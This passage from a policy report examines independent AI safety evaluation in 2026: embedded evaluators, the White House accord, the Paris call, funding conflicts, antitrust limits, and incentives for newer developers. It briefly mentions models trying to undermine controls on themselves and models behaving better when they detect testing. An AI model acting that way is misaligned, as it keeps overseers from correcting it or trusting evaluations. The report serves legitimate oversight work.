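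METR has employee-level access at Anthropic for a team of six, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's access is limited, but Apollo is allowed to explain the limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's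 promise of employee-level access.

These projects should reveal more about each company than a benchmark can, but they may not make the companies comparable, because each team asks different questions and has different access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. If every company had to make the same claims, such as that its monitoring covers all internal use of its models, readers could compare the results.

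#### The White House accord and the Paris call

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee to review both sets of findings. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement.

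The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says the accord's commitments appear to add little to what leading developers had already promised. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but an outside auditor could be a bigger change for xAI, whose Grok 4 card named no outside testers. Results will still be hard to compare if each auditor checks a company against the company's own standards. The accord also says the companies will meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually solve this problem.

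By mid-November, six governments and ten companies supported a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Its signatories promise to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or the American and Chinese governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

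| Arrangement | Established developers | Newer developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | All three | None in late 2025 | Operating |
| Testing by CAISI and UK AISI | Voluntary access before release | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai models tested after launch | Continuing |
| Cross-evaluation | OpenAI and Anthropic | None | Completed as a pilot in 2025 |
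| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | All three | None among the planners | Planned, with launch hoped for by early 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | None reported | First agreements in place |
| White House accord | All three | xAI | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| Paris call | Anthropic and OpenAI | Mistral | Signed, with enforcement unclear |

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have joined none of the industry arrangements whose members are known. Mistral and xAI have each signed one recent pledge. So the newer developers whose safety practices outsiders know least about mostly don't take part in these arrangements, and the state laws mostly don't cover them either.

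### Too few testers, and who pays them

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Limits on access make short deadlines worse. If five teams equally share a connection that handles 100,000 requests a day, each gets 20,000. A thorough test that needs 300,000 requests would take each team 15 days, so if the company allows five days, each would complete a third of its test.

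More time would not solve everything, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better than they would otherwise. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying how a model behaves in ordinary internal work, but there are very few of them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a security specialist told Global Security Mag, contrasting METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks. A small team can still check a few important claims well, provided that readers know what it left out, so Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work matters.

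Sharing evaluations could also make better use of scarce testers. If eight customers each want to know whether a model resists hijacking, one trusted test can replace eight. Companies could also pool computing power, which Felstead thinks would particularly help smaller developers. A new standards body might at first worsen the shortage of testers by recruiting from existing organisations. According to 李, its possible scientific advisers included the head of METR and an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though the planners had not contacted everyone on their list.

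Payment is a harder problem, because an evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If an evaluator earned $5 million from an audit and $100 million from other work with the same company, a harsh report would put the $100 million at risk as well.

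Nonprofits could fund evaluations themselves, an option Anthropic is discussing for pilot projects, but they have far less money. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent board could assign the evaluators so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Hassabis's original proposal could have worked this way, since the industry would pay and the government would supervise.

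Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its permission to see an unreleased model. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Employees may also hesitate to speak openly with evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A law that guaranteed access would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which includes compulsory outside assessments.

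### Secrecy and antitrust law

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from each other. A detailed description of a filter can help people evade it, and access to an unreleased model may reveal a rival's product plans. An outside tester can see both and publish only a score and an explanation. This works less well between countries. An American company is unlikely to give a Chinese rival early access to its best model, especially after the allegation that Moonshot AI trained K3 on Anthropic's answers. Each country's institute could run the same test and exchange results with the other, but each side would need a way to check that the other had run it properly.

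Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks testing each other's models and sharing incident reports would probably be legal. Agreeing on what to do after a bad result carries more legal risk.

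He illustrates this with a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would pause work on similar models whenever one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, a court has no agreement to rule against. A contract to pause could count as an illegal limit on output. Using a common auditor whose findings oblige everyone to pause might be easier to defend, but would still carry some legal risk. Companies that pause because a law requires it do not face that risk.

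The legally safest course is therefore to publish common test results and leave each company to respond. This may still slow a race if companies that can observe each other hold back, as they sometimes do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

According to the Center for AI Safety, a complaint filed in 2026 accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The complaint shows that the risk of a lawsuit is real, but not that the companies broke the law.

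Felstead suggests that Congress adapt a 1993 law on joint research, which requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits and lets companies limit damages to the actual harm instead of the usual three times that amount. The law doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to a specific danger. He also favours an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats.

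Regulators could act sooner by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors that include a safe zone for AI safety, though private plaintiffs could still sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their previous guidelines in December 2024. They have since asked for comments on a replacement, but had not issued one when *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared. Bringing back the old text would do little for the leading AI companies, because one of its main safe zones covered only partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House accord's promise of regular meetings might work as the antitrust waiver Amodei has asked for, but a voluntary accord can't change the law that a court applies, so it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits either.

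#### Does cooperation protect the leaders?

Critics also object to the cooperation itself. *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has similarly warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors. This criticism could also apply to the planned standards body, because three leading companies would design rules that might later bind newcomers. Those rules might, for instance, require monitoring that no developer can carry out on downloaded weights.

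Newcomers would have less to fear from a body that only ran tests. It could publish its methods, charge small developers nothing and let their representatives vote on which tests to use, while leaving decisions about releases to companies and governments. But it would have less power over a careless company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find. A government is better placed to impose that requirement than a group of rival developers, because it doesn't profit when a newcomer fails.

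### What would bring in newer and foreign developers

A developer that gains nothing from a good score has little reason to pay for a test, but government purchasing rules could change that. Suppose a test costs $1 million a year and public agencies buy only from companies that publish the result. A developer that earns a 20% profit on $15 million in public contracts makes $3 million, so it takes the test. A developer with the same margin on $2 million in contracts makes only $400,000, so it gives up the contracts. Purchasing rules might therefore influence xAI in the United States or Mistral in Europe, but not a Chinese company that gives away its model weights and sells little to Western governments.

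Cloud companies have more influence over open models. A firm that rents out access to large models such as K3 could refuse to offer any model without a shared test result, and could run the test itself if the developer did not cooperate. Microsoft already evaluates models for its catalogue, which is how it found weaknesses in Grok 4. But a host may have a financial interest in the results. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. An independent tester would have to apply the same standard to every model, including those from developers the host had invested in. App stores could set similar terms for chatbot apps, but these would not affect people who download weights. Determined criminals could also rent computers from a less demanding host, so cloud terms would do more to reward careful developers than to stop the worst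 misuse.

Insurers can't yet price the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they could start by insuring businesses that use AI. A hospital might pay a lower premium if its model had passed a recognised test for hijacking, which would lead developers to compete to pass the test. Like customer demand, this would do little to reduce the risk of biological weapons.

Free public testing has the widest appeal because it saves developers money and gives an unfamiliar company a credible outside assessment, such as CAISI's favourable hijacking results for GLM-5.2. Developers that expect bad results will be less willing to take part, so testers would need to publish refusals along with the scores.

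Chinese developers may not trust a test from an agency whose parent department calls them adversaries. They might accept one run by a Chinese institute using internationally agreed methods, and the Beijing institute that ranked Claude models first has shown that a developer's nationality need not decide the result. Mistral signed the Paris call, which suggests that a newer developer may be more willing to join an effort its own government supports. However, Mistral did not keep its promise from the Seoul summit, so its signature doesn't guarantee action.
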